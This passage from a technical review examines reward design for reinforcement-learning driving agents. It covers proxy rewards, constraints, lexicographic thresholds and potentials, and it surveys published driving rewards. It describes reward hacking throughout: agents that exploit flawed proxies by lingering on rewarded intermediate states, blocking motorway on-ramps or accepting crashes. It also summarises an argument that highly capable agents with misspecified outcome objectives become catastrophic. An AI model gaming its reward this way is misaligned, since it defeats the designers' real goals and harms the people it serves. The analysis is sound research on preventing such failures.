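*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. It addresses Neth's criticism that a simplified measure may cover everything people care about and still be cruder than their real values. The result depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. If the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this type leads a strong enough optimiser to a state worth η or less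 exactly when the frontier contains such a state. In the paper's example, a restaurant's agent has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both, but it can still end up serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction entirely.

Suppose the attributes for the first two roads are the value of arriving and freedom from jolts. Both roads are on the frontier, since one is quicker and the other smoother. Parking isn't, because the smooth road is equally free of jolts and also reaches the destination. No positive weights on these two attributes can therefore make parking optimal. If the jolts reduce the value by 2, the worst result of a wrong weight is taking the rough road, worth 7, instead of the smooth one, worth 8.1. The bonus for smooth steps did worse because it rewarded time spent in comfort, which passengers don't want more of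 for its own sake.

This partly supports Knox and colleagues. A car trained on the right attributes with the wrong weights at least ends up on the frontier, where any loss on one attribute comes with a gain on another. Cross and colleagues also stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

The reply about true attributes also assumes that the designer has correctly distinguished outcomes from hints. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm a small mistake can do. Its example has a waiting state with no reward, a stepping stone with a reward of -1, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent should pass through the stepping stone to the goal, after which it returns to a long wait. Suppose the designer's reward instead gives M/20 for being on the stepping stone. If M is 20 and the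 wait lasts about a hundred steps, staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step, while going through the goal earns about 0.2. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is -1 on every step, the worst result possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example when M is large enough and the wait is long enough, even if the designer mixes only a small, fixed share of each state's value (the future reward it leads to) into its reward. A designer could use the same values as a potential without harm.

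The result depends on a goal that the agent can't revisit often and a useful intermediate state in which it can linger. Driving has both, since a car arrives once per trip but can wait at a junction indefinitely, keeping a large gap to the traffic. If the gap matters only because it prevents crashes, rewarding it directly encourages waiting. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more general.

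### When no disagreement is possible

A stricter test is whether a designer could optimise a proxy without any risk of this sort. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable pair must either rank all policies identically or include a reward that rates every policy the same. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the present state and action (averaged over the possible next states).

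The reason is that random choices can reveal any difference in weight. Suppose the real penalty for the jolts is 2 and the designer sets w = 1.5. The smooth road, the rough road and parking then have real totals of 8.1, 7 and 0 and training totals of 8.1, 7.5 and 0, so their order is the same. But a car that takes the smooth road on nine mornings out of ten and stays parked on the tenth averages 7.29 on both scales. That is better than the rough road's real total of 7 but worse than its training total of 7.5, so the pair is hackable.

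The two rewards disagree even about nearly optimal policies. One car takes the smooth road except for one trip in ten on the rough road, and another takes the smooth road except for one morning in a hundred, when it stays parked. The second car has the higher real average, 8.02 to 7.99, but the first scores higher in training, 8.04 to 8.02.

Nobody is harmed in this example, since the smooth road is best on both scales. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. The definition counts every disagreement, even over policies that training would never produce.

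Safe simplifications exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving items out is safe in this example if together they are worth no more than any single item the reward includes. In the two-road example, the designer could leave out the jolts if their harm to the passengers were less than 0.9.

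*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem about finite lists of policies. If each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected visits to each state and action, the theorem holds only when the points don't all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them must either match the true reward's ranking or reverse it, so no harmless simplification is possible.

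### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated about British monetary policy, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. People usually expect optimising a proxy to help at first and do harm later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this pattern by treating policies as points and rewards as directions.

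Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so raising the return means moving the point in the direction the reward gives. The possible points form a solid with flat sides. The angle between a proxy reward and the true reward measures how much they differ, after discarding differences that no policy can affect. An angle of zero means that they rank all policies the same way.

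A walker in a fenced field wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. Each step north-east also takes the walker north, until they reach a fence that runs slightly south of east. The only way to get further north-east is then to follow the fence, which takes the walker a little south with every step. Similarly, optimising a proxy improves the true return at first if the angle between the proxy and the true objective is below 90 degrees, but the true return may fall once the policy reaches a limit of what is possible.

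Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to get proxies at different angles to the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure comes from random rewards in artificial environments, so it isn't an estimate of how often a comfort term would fail.

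They also give a stopping rule. If the designer knows that the proxy is at most an angle θ from the true reward, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. For the walker, θ is 45 degrees, so the limit is about 71% of the gain per metre from walking straight north-east. Following a fence that runs one metre south for every five metres east gives only about 55%, so the walker stops at the fence.

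The rule prevented every such fall in the experiments, but it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle would fall, and on average this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds. To apply the rule to comfort, someone would need to know how far jerk can depart from what passengers feel, which is often unknown.

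*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for methods that select among a language model's answers, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, under certain conditions. Where this holds, a designer who can check the true reward now and then can stop strengthening selection at the first decline. Karwowski and colleagues don't find such a simple rule for policies in general, since the true reward may start to decline at each new boundary.

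### Staying close to ordinary driving

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. Under its definition, a reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of some *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A poor result that still beats human driving doesn't count as hacking, so the definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

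The road with the swells fits it well. If each trip is a single choice of road, and human drivers take the swells on one trip in a hundred and split the rest evenly between the other two roads, then the training totals for their trips correlate with the real totals at about 0.86. A car that maximises the training reward, however, always takes the swells, for a real total of 6, while the human drivers average about 7.5.

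Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the real improvement over the base policy:

real gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It grows fast when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely did. Always taking the smooth road gives a χ² of about 1, and always taking the swells gives 99.

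One way to apply the formula is to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy. With the penalty size given by the theorem, about 0.29 in this example, the best policy under the penalized proxy takes the smooth road on roughly 95% of trips and the swells on the rest. Its real total is about 8.0, which is better than the human drivers' total and close to the best possible 8.1, even though the sensor still can't detect swells.

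In a traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded automated cars for average speed, and the cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Travel time was about 25 times that of simulated human driving. When training included the penalty for departing from the base policy, travel time fell to about half that of simulated human driving.

This protection requires an estimate of r, and therefore some data on real comfort. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that does things the base policy never did. If no human driver ever took the smooth road, the method would keep the car off it too. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement either, because the lower limit can be negative.

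*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adds that the method gives only a weak guarantee against the worst proxy and can't easily use what a designer already knows about the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy itself, and proves that the optimal policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. In the example, that feedback would have to come from passengers reporting the swells.

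### More capable agents

Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes, and comfort is an outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a fixed reward for outcomes becomes dangerous once the agent is capable enough. They model an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for a proxy. They call a result catastrophic if it scores below a threshold, which is set no higher than what a policy with no information would achieve. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while an extremely capable one with a badly specified goal might rearrange the world to reach it.

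Under their conditions, a designer could avoid catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. They assume that the proxy contains no information about the particular environment beyond what can be inferred from the true preferences, so their result doesn't cover a designer who rewrites the reward after seeing what the agent can do. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. A car that can only steer, accelerate and brake is already limited in this way, so an error in its comfort term is more likely to make a passenger queasy than to cause a catastrophe, though an error in a safety term can still kill someone.

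## Constraints, priority orderings and other mixed designs in theory

If a designer sets a limit on rough rides instead of a penalty for them, the training algorithm has to find the size of the penalty. The limit and the penalty are closely, but not perfectly, related mathematically.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) defines J_r(π) as the expected discounted total reward under a policy π, and J_c(π) as the expected discounted total cost. The solution to a constrained problem is the policy with the highest J_r(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit.

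In the two-road example, suppose the car incurs a cost of 1 when it turns onto the rough road, and d = 0.25. J_c is then the share of trips on the rough road. Always taking the smooth road meets the limit and returns 8.1, but the car can do better by choosing at random. If it takes the rough road on a share p of its trips, the return is

9p + 8.1(1 − p) = 8.1 + 0.9p

This rises with p, so the best permitted policy takes the rough road a quarter of the time and returns 8.325.

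The usual way to solve such a problem is through its *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, is the amount by which each unit of cost lowers L. If λ is below 0.9, the policy with the highest L always takes the rough road, and L is 9 − 0.75λ. Above 0.9, that policy always takes the smooth road, and L is 8.1 + 0.25λ. The solution is the λ that minimizes this highest L, which is 0.9, where both expressions equal the constrained return of 8.325.

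This is also the weight at which a direct penalty makes the two roads tie. An agent trained through the Lagrangian maximises reward minus λ times cost, so a constraint behaves like a direct term whose weight the algorithm chooses.

The designer can also use the multiplier to check the limit. A multiplier of 0.9 means that allowing one more rough trip in ten would raise the return by 0.09. If the harm to passengers from a rough trip is really 2, the multiplier is too low and the limit is too loose. The constrained policy is then worth 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 8.1 = 7.825 to them, less than the 8.1 they would get from taking the smooth road every time.

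### Where the match with a penalty stops

Knowing λ is not enough to recover the policy. With a penalty of exactly 0.9, every mixture of the two roads scores 8.1, including taking the rough road on every trip. At 0.89 the car always takes the rough road, and at 0.91 it never does, so no fixed weight makes taking it on one trip in four the only best policy. Karwowski and colleagues picture the policies as filling a solid with flat sides. A penalty changes the direction in which the agent moves through the solid, but the agent still ends at one of the original corners. A limit slices the solid and creates new corners partway along the original edges, and these new corners are mixtures.

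A mixture may not be what the designer intended, because one passenger in four gets the whole rough ride. The limit also applies to an average, so a limit of 0.25 jolts per trip allows either one jolt on every fourth trip or 25 jolts on every hundredth. Mani and colleagues treat rare trips with very high costs as a separate problem for this reason. A designer who cares about the difference has to limit something else, such as the probability of more than three jolts on a trip.

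The algorithm also has to find λ. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives the standard rule. After each round of training, the algorithm adds a step size times (J_c − d) to λ, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the car learns the best policy for the current λ in every round.

| Round | λ | Road taken | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
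| 1 | 0 | Rough | +0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | Rough | +0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Rough | +0.375 |
| 4 | 1.125 | Smooth | −0.125 |
| 5 | 1.0 | Smooth | −0.125 |
| 6 | 0.875 | Rough | +0.375 |
| 7 | 1.25 | Smooth | −0.125 |
| 8 | 1.125 | Smooth | −0.125 |
| 9 | 1.0 | Smooth | −0.125 |
| 10 | 0.875 | Rough | +0.375 |

From round 6 the pattern repeats every four rounds, and the car takes the rough road in one round of each cycle. The average over a cycle meets the limit exactly, but each round's policy either breaks the limit on every trip or is smoother than necessary. The passengers get whichever policy the car has when training stops. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, but Belouadah and colleagues describe the same lag, in which the policy behaves unsafely while the multiplier is small and too cautiously once it has grown.

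Another approach is to penalise only the excess over the limit. Suppose the car maximises 8.1 + 0.9p minus w times the amount by which p exceeds 0.25. Any w above 0.9 then gives p = 0.25 exactly. Mathematicians call this an *exact penalty*, and the designer needs only an upper bound on λ to use it. However, the objective has a sharp corner at the limit, which is awkward for gradient-based methods.

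Squaring the excess removes the corner, but the penalty is then no longer exact. With a penalty of k/2 times the squared excess, the best p is 0.25 + 0.9/k, which is 0.34 for k = 10 and 0.259 for k = 100. It never reaches 0.25, because at the limit the squared penalty has zero slope while the reward has a slope of 0.9. Belouadah and colleagues combine a squared penalty with a multiplier. The multiplier offsets the reward's slope at the limit, and the squared term pushes a policy back only after it has crossed the limit. They prove that the combination has the same solutions as the original constrained problem, in the sense that they satisfy the same first-order conditions for an optimum.

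An exact penalty can't simply go into the reward function, because it depends on p, an average over many trips, and the agent receives reward one trip at a time. If the reward function subtracts w times each trip's excess over 0.25, a rough trip loses 0.75w and a smooth trip loses nothing. The expected penalty is then 0.75wp, which is again linear in p, and the car switches from always rough to always smooth at w = 1.2.

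### What a limit adds

A limit is stated in units that people can discuss. "A quarter of trips" means the same whatever the discount factor γ or the size of the arrival reward. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a car with a limit of 0.25 still takes the rough road on one trip in four, and the multiplier falls from 0.9 to about 0.1.

In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) set the cost to 1 when the agent violates a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the episode. The expected total cost is then the probability that an episode ends in a violation, so the designer only has to detect violations and decide how often they are tolerable.

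They discount the cost over time, however, so on a long trip the limit no longer corresponds to a failure rate. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash one minute into the drive counts as 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024. A car that crashed after one minute on every trip would meet a limit of 0.01. A designer who wants the limit to mean a failure rate should not discount the cost.

Because the car gets no reward for comfort beyond the limit, it cannot accumulate reward by staying parked, as it could with the comfort bonus. But it will impose all the discomfort the limit allows whenever rough roads are faster, even if the passengers would have much preferred a slower, smoother trip.

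### What a limit leaves unsolved

The measure is no better than before. The road whose swells the accelerometer misses has a recorded cost of zero and satisfies any limit.

The designer also has to choose the threshold, and one that suits one day may not suit the next. Suppose a flood turns the smooth road into a detour of 30 steps, which returns about 0.47. A car with a direct penalty of 2 would switch to the rough road. A car with the 0.25 limit would still take the detour on three trips in four, giving up about 8.5 of return for each rough trip avoided.

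If the flood closes the smooth road completely, the best policy within the limit takes the rough road one morning in four and otherwise stays parked. If staying parked isn't allowed either, every policy breaks the limit, so the problem has no solution and λ rises by 0.375 every round until training ends. Belouadah and colleagues rule this out by assuming that some policy stays strictly within the limit. A direct penalty doesn't need this assumption, because some available policy always has the highest score.

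Berducci and Grosu's training rule avoids an unattainable limit by comparing each new policy with the current one. The algorithm reweights trips recorded under the current policy by how likely the new policy would have been to make the same choices. It adopts the new policy only if a statistical test shows, with a chosen level of confidence, that its expected costs are no higher than the current policy's. This works even from an unsafe starting policy, but the guarantee is then weak because the new policy only has to be no worse than an unsafe one.

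### Ranking the objectives instead

With a lexicographic ordering, the designer ranks the objectives instead of setting weights or limits. The agent maximises the top objective and uses the next one only to choose among policies that tie on the first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms for this and prove that these converge to the right policies under certain conditions. They recommend the approach when a designer wants an agent to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be.

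If comfort comes first in the two-road example, the smooth road and staying parked tie because neither involves a rough trip, and the arrival reward breaks the tie in favor of the smooth road. If arrival comes first, the result depends on the discount. With γ = 1, the roads tie on arrival, so the car takes the smooth road for comfort. With γ = 0.99, they don't tie, so comfort has no influence.

Lexicographic problems are closely related to constrained ones. One family of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms first optimises the top objective, then maximises the next one while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the value already reached. This limit can always be met because the agent has already met it, whereas a limit chosen in advance may be impossible to meet.

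The drawback is that if options never tie on the top objective, the objectives below it have no effect. Suppose safety comes first, and the chance of a crash is two in a million on the rough road, one in a million on the smooth road and zero when parked. The car stays parked, however large the rewards for arrival and comfort. In one of Skalse and colleagues' test grids, a random push replaced the agent's move a tenth of the time, so passing near unsafe squares always carried some risk. The safest agent earned no reward on that grid, but two of their other lexicographic agents did, so the strict ordering may not be the only cause.

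Their first family of algorithms compares Q-values and keeps every action whose value is within a tolerance τ of the best. Some tolerance is necessary because two estimates learned from noisy experience almost never match exactly. The convergence proof requires τ to be smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' true values, which Skalse and colleagues call quite a strong condition, since it is usually impossible to know that gap beforehand. For any τ, they prove that the loss on the top objective is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With a tolerance of 0.05, the loss could therefore be as high as 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and 5 at γ = 0.99.

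A designer can also make τ large on purpose. With arrival first, γ = 0.9 and τ just above 0.9, the smooth road counts as tied with the rough one, so comfort determines the choice. The value 0.9 has now appeared as a penalty weight, a multiplier and a tolerance, and in each case it is the arrival value that passengers give up to avoid the rough road.

### Thresholds

A more common remedy is to cap an objective, so that anything good enough counts as equally good. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes *thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*, which replaces each Q-value with the smaller of that value and a threshold. Suppose arrival comes first, with a threshold of 8. The rough road's 9 and the smooth road's 8.1 both become 8, so comfort decides and picks the smooth road. An arrival after four steps is worth only 7.29, so the threshold amounts to a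 deadline of three steps. Similarly, a crash threshold of one in 100,000 would make both roads count as safe enough, and the parked car would start driving.

Thresholds can also select compromises that no weight would. Suppose a third road takes two steps, has half as many jolts as the rough road, and charges a toll that lowers its return to 8.4. If the direct penalty is w for the rough road's jolts, and therefore w/2 for the toll road's, the toll road beats the smooth road only if w is below 0.6 and beats the rough road only if w is above 1.2, so no weight makes it optimal. A limit of 0.5 on the expected cost doesn't select it either, because tossing a coin between the other two roads meets the limit and returns 8.55 on average. But if comfort comes first, with a threshold at half the rough road's jolts, the toll road and the smooth road tie on comfort. The arrival reward then breaks the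 tie in favor of the toll road, and every passenger gets a moderate ride.

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) discuss this weakness of weighted sums and add that suitable weights are hard to find. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) show how many policies weighted sums can miss. They trained agents to steer a simulated submarine to treasure, where the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. Ten policies lay on the Pareto frontier, but after training with 100 different sets of weights, the agents had settled on only two of them, one going to the nearest treasure and the other to the most valuable.

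But thresholds cause their own problem. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods of this kind were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them, and that they sometimes failed to reach the goal. The equation covers only what is still to come. Suppose the threshold is two jolts per trip, and the car has already had two when it reaches a junction. A road with two more jolts still counts as acceptable, so the trip ends with four. The designer can add the number of past jolts to the state, but then the agent has many more states to learn about. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* leaves this flaw in place and recommends its method only for tasks that tolerate small local mistakes.

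Somebody still has to choose the thresholds. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) propose letting the user's reactions set them after training. Their agent first learns a set of policies on the Pareto frontier. When a simulated user reacts badly to something the agent does, the agent apologises and changes its thresholds, which switches it to another of those policies. In a car, a passenger who winces at jolts would get a stricter comfort threshold from then on. Harland and colleagues warn that a time penalty can interfere, since it favours whichever priority is quicker to satisfy. The threshold for speed has to be loose enough for the agent to meet the others.

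### Rulebooks for driving

Real driving has many more than three priorities. Berducci and Grosu cite a figure of more than 200 requirements for judging a driving decision. A *rulebook* is a formalism for such lists. The designer ranks rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. For example, a rule against hitting pedestrians might rank above rules for smoothness and quiet, with those two left unranked against each other.

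A lexicographic learner needs a complete ranking, because it must always be able to pick an action. A rulebook can leave two trips unranked, for example when one is smoother and the other quieter. That is acceptable for judging trips that a car has already made or planned. According to Berducci and Grosu, researchers have used rulebooks to evaluate a planner's behaviour and to generate difficult test scenarios. To train a policy from a rulebook, the designer would have to settle the unranked pairs with weights, thresholds or an arbitrary order.

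### A safety limit with a comfort potential

Berducci and Grosu divide requirements into safety, the target and comfort, in decreasing order of importance. They treat safety requirements as constraints and reward the agent for reaching the target. Comfort affects training only through a potential, which gives the comfort score more weight as the agent gets closer to the target. In one of their examples, a cart balancing a pole has to tilt it to pass under an obstacle, and comfort means keeping the pole near upright as often as possible.

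They state as a corollary that a policy that is optimal with the potential is also optimal without it. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, as it does in unconstrained problems, and leaves the costs unchanged, so the same policies meet the limit. If the designer adds Φ = −4 on the rough road to the constrained two-road problem, the car still takes that road on a quarter of its trips, and λ is still 0.9.

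By their corollary, comfort does not affect which policy is optimal. This is consistent with the part of their specification that counts a task as satisfied however uncomfortable the result, but not with their description of comfort requirements as secondary objectives that the agent should optimise as long as they don't interfere with safety or the target. To fit that description, comfort would have to break ties between policies that do equally well on safety and the target, which a potential can't do. The score they use to compare trained agents does reward comfort, with a weight of 0.25, compared with 1 for safety and 0.5 for the target. An agent can therefore raise its score through behaviour that makes no difference to its training objective. Ranking comfort third in a lexicographic ordering, after safety and the target, would match the description better.

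### A potential as an objective of its own

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues also use a potential, but to change behaviour. Following Amodei and colleagues' proposal to penalise side effects, they measure an agent's impact on its surroundings with a potential-based term. They keep this term as a separate objective and use several rules based on lexicographic ordering to choose actions.

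Whether such a term has any effect depends on the potential at the end of the episode. Suppose the potential is 0 while a vase is intact and −1 once it has broken, with no discounting. A robot that breaks the vase loses 1. If the final potential returns to 0, the robot regains the 1, so every policy has the same total impact and the choice depends entirely on the next objective. The impact objective can influence the choice only if the final potential remains at −1, in which case its total is the net change the robot leaves behind. Moving a vase out of the way and putting it back then gives a total of 0, while breaking it gives −1.

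Mannion and colleagues prove that, with several objectives, potential-based shaping of each one leaves the Pareto frontier unchanged. In an episode of fixed length, however, shaping leaves a term that depends on the final state, and so on the policy, unless the final potential is zero. This term is a mistake to avoid in ordinary shaping, but an impact measure relies on it entirely to influence the policy.

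A potential suits lasting damage better than discomfort. One that measures how much the car is shaking now returns to zero once the car stops, however bad the ride was. To capture discomfort, the potential would have to include a count of the jolts that remains when the ride ends, which makes it an ordinary penalty.

Thresholds can also undo invariance when the final potential is zero. Suppose the deadline example has a threshold of 8 on arrival, with comfort second, and the designer adds a potential to the arrival objective that is 0.5 at the start and zero everywhere else. Both roads lose 0.5, so the rough road returns 8.5 and the smooth road 7.6. Only the rough road now reaches the threshold, so the car switches to it, even though the Pareto frontier still contains the same two policies, as Mannion and colleagues' theorem guarantees. The designer can prevent this by also lowering the threshold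 by 0.5. A fixed tolerance like the one Skalse and colleagues use avoids the problem because it compares each action's value with the best action's, and shaping shifts both equally.

Vamplew and colleagues also found that noisy Q-value estimates interfere with this kind of action choice. A small error can put an action's estimated value on the wrong side of a threshold, so that a different objective determines the choice.

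### Advice that fades out

Shaping can also be temporary. The method that Behboudian and colleagues proposed after finding the error in dynamic potential-based advice leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the true reward and, separately, the long-run value A(s, a) of following the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone, has variants that also use advice to bias the choice of action, but these variants model only the trainer's immediate feedback.

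Suppose the advice favours the smooth road by 2, C is 50, and the car already has accurate Q-values for both roads. The car takes the smooth road while 2ξ is more than 0.9, which is the case for the first 28 episodes. From the 29th on, it takes the rough road. As with a potential, comfort does not affect the final policy.

The speed of fading has to match the quality of the advice. On their two-by-two grid, Behboudian and colleagues got the best results with C = 50 for good advice and C = 5 for bad advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good therefore doesn't know how long to keep it.

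Fading advice is strongest early in training, when the multiplier λ is still near zero, but it only delays the violations that occur before λ has risen. While the advice keeps the car on the smooth road, the measured cost is below the limit, so the update rule holds λ at zero. When the advice fades, the car turns onto the rough road with no penalty in place, and the three rounds of violations from the start of the multiplier example happen then. To avoid this, the designer would have to start λ at a reasonable estimate and hold it there until the advice has faded completely.

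## Surveys of published driving rewards and of what passengers feel

Potentials, multipliers and thresholds help only a designer who has decided which terms define good driving and which are there to speed up learning. Published papers rarely record that decision. Knox and colleagues looked for it in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 from leading robotics and machine learning venues and six from respected venues on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten to examine closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode, so they got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the authors.

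| Question | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping? | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Do the authors separate the shaping from the true reward? | 0 of the 8 closely examined papers with shaping |
| Does a crash halfway score higher than staying parked? | 7 of 9 |
| Does the reward require safer driving than a drunk teenager's? | 0 of 9 |
| Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | 10 of 10 |
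| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the first row depends on judgement, because most authors don't say which terms they mean as hints. The hints they identified include penalties for changing lanes and for having the turn signal on, and a bonus for overtaking. None of the eight papers in the second row discussed whether its hints could change the optimal policy. Only three of the eight reported the return their trained agents achieved. In the other five, a reader can't easily tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from an agent that failed to maximise it.

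Knox and colleagues looked for missing outcomes by checking each reward against eight things that matter in driving, including fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law and passenger experience. Most rewards covered progress, time and collisions. LeTS-Drive, the system for driving through crowds, penalizes accelerating, which arguably touches on passenger experience, but the penalty doesn't measure jerk or the fear that late braking causes.

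### How many safe trips make up for a crash

Knox and colleagues compared two imagined trips, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They presume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They estimated the undiscounted return of each trip for the nine rewards that allowed such an estimate.

The reward in the original paper on the CARLA driving simulator gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501 and a parked car scores 0. Six other rewards also score the crashing car above the parked one. One of them comes from a racing video game, where Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards don't apply.

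Two rewards passed, and the survey's next test for these was how often a car could crash before its reward favoured staying parked. One, from a paper by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing an intersection about 20 metres wide. It subtracts 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A completed crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and a car that waits until time runs out scores −1. A completed crossing is therefore worth 1.8 more than waiting and a crash 9.1 less, so about five completed crossings make up for one crash.

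The general calculation finds the share p of successful trips at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, called the *indifference point*:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of a trip. For the intersection, p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. A car at that point completes p/(1 − p) trips and half of another for every crash, so it drives about 110 metres per collision. A car that crashes slightly less often than that scores higher than one that stays put. Discounting with γ = 0.99 at each 0.2-second step raises the distance only to about 145 metres.

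The strictest reward, from LeTS-Drive, has its indifference point at about one kilometre per collision. (The appendix lists a return of −515.71 for the crash, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty. The full penalty gives about −2,342, which matches the one-kilometre figure.) For comparison, Knox and colleagues calculated a collision rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37, an estimate of the added risk from heavy drinking. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that would count as acceptable.

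To require driving as safe as theirs, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 instead of 10. An agent facing such a penalty might learn, correctly, that it drives too badly to drive at all, and stop moving before it could improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the agent could start from a reasonably good policy, or that the penalty could start small and grow to its true value during training. In the second case, the temporarily reduced penalty would be a form of shaping that ends before it can affect the final policy.

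An indifference point describes the reward, not how a car trained on it will drive. A completed trip scores higher than a crash under all of these rewards, so an agent that can learn to drive safely still has an incentive to do so. The point matters when the agent can't avoid every crash, or when driving a little faster adds more reward than the extra crashes take away. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers they surveyed, and suggest that designers would have noticed any such behaviour and changed the reward until it stopped.

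### Staying in the middle of the track

They did find a milder loophole, in the racing game. Jaritz and colleagues trained a car with this reward at each step:

r = v(cos α − d)

Here v is the car's speed along the road, α is the angle between the car's heading and the road, and d is the distance from the middle of the road. When the car points straight along the road, cos α = 1, and its reward is v in the middle of the road and 0.8v at d = 0.2. At d = 0.2 it therefore has to drive 25% faster to get the same reward.

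Racing drivers often get through a bend faster by cutting across the inside. The reward discouraged this, and Jaritz and colleagues reported that "the car will always try to remain in the track center". Of the eight closely examined papers with shaping, only theirs discussed a harmful effect of it. They also tried a reward with no penalty until the car's distance from the track center exceeds half the width of the road, which lets the car use the whole track.

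As a potential of −d, set to zero at the end of the race, the same hint would have left the fastest line optimal.

### Tuning a reward until the car drives well

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward had written it as a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the result. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, from 2026, still attributes its reward values to "empirical fine-tuning".

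Knox and colleagues accept tuning a separate shaping term by trial and error, because that term is part of the solution. Tuning the true objective this way changes the problem to suit one solution, and the resulting reward may work only with the algorithm and training length the designer used.

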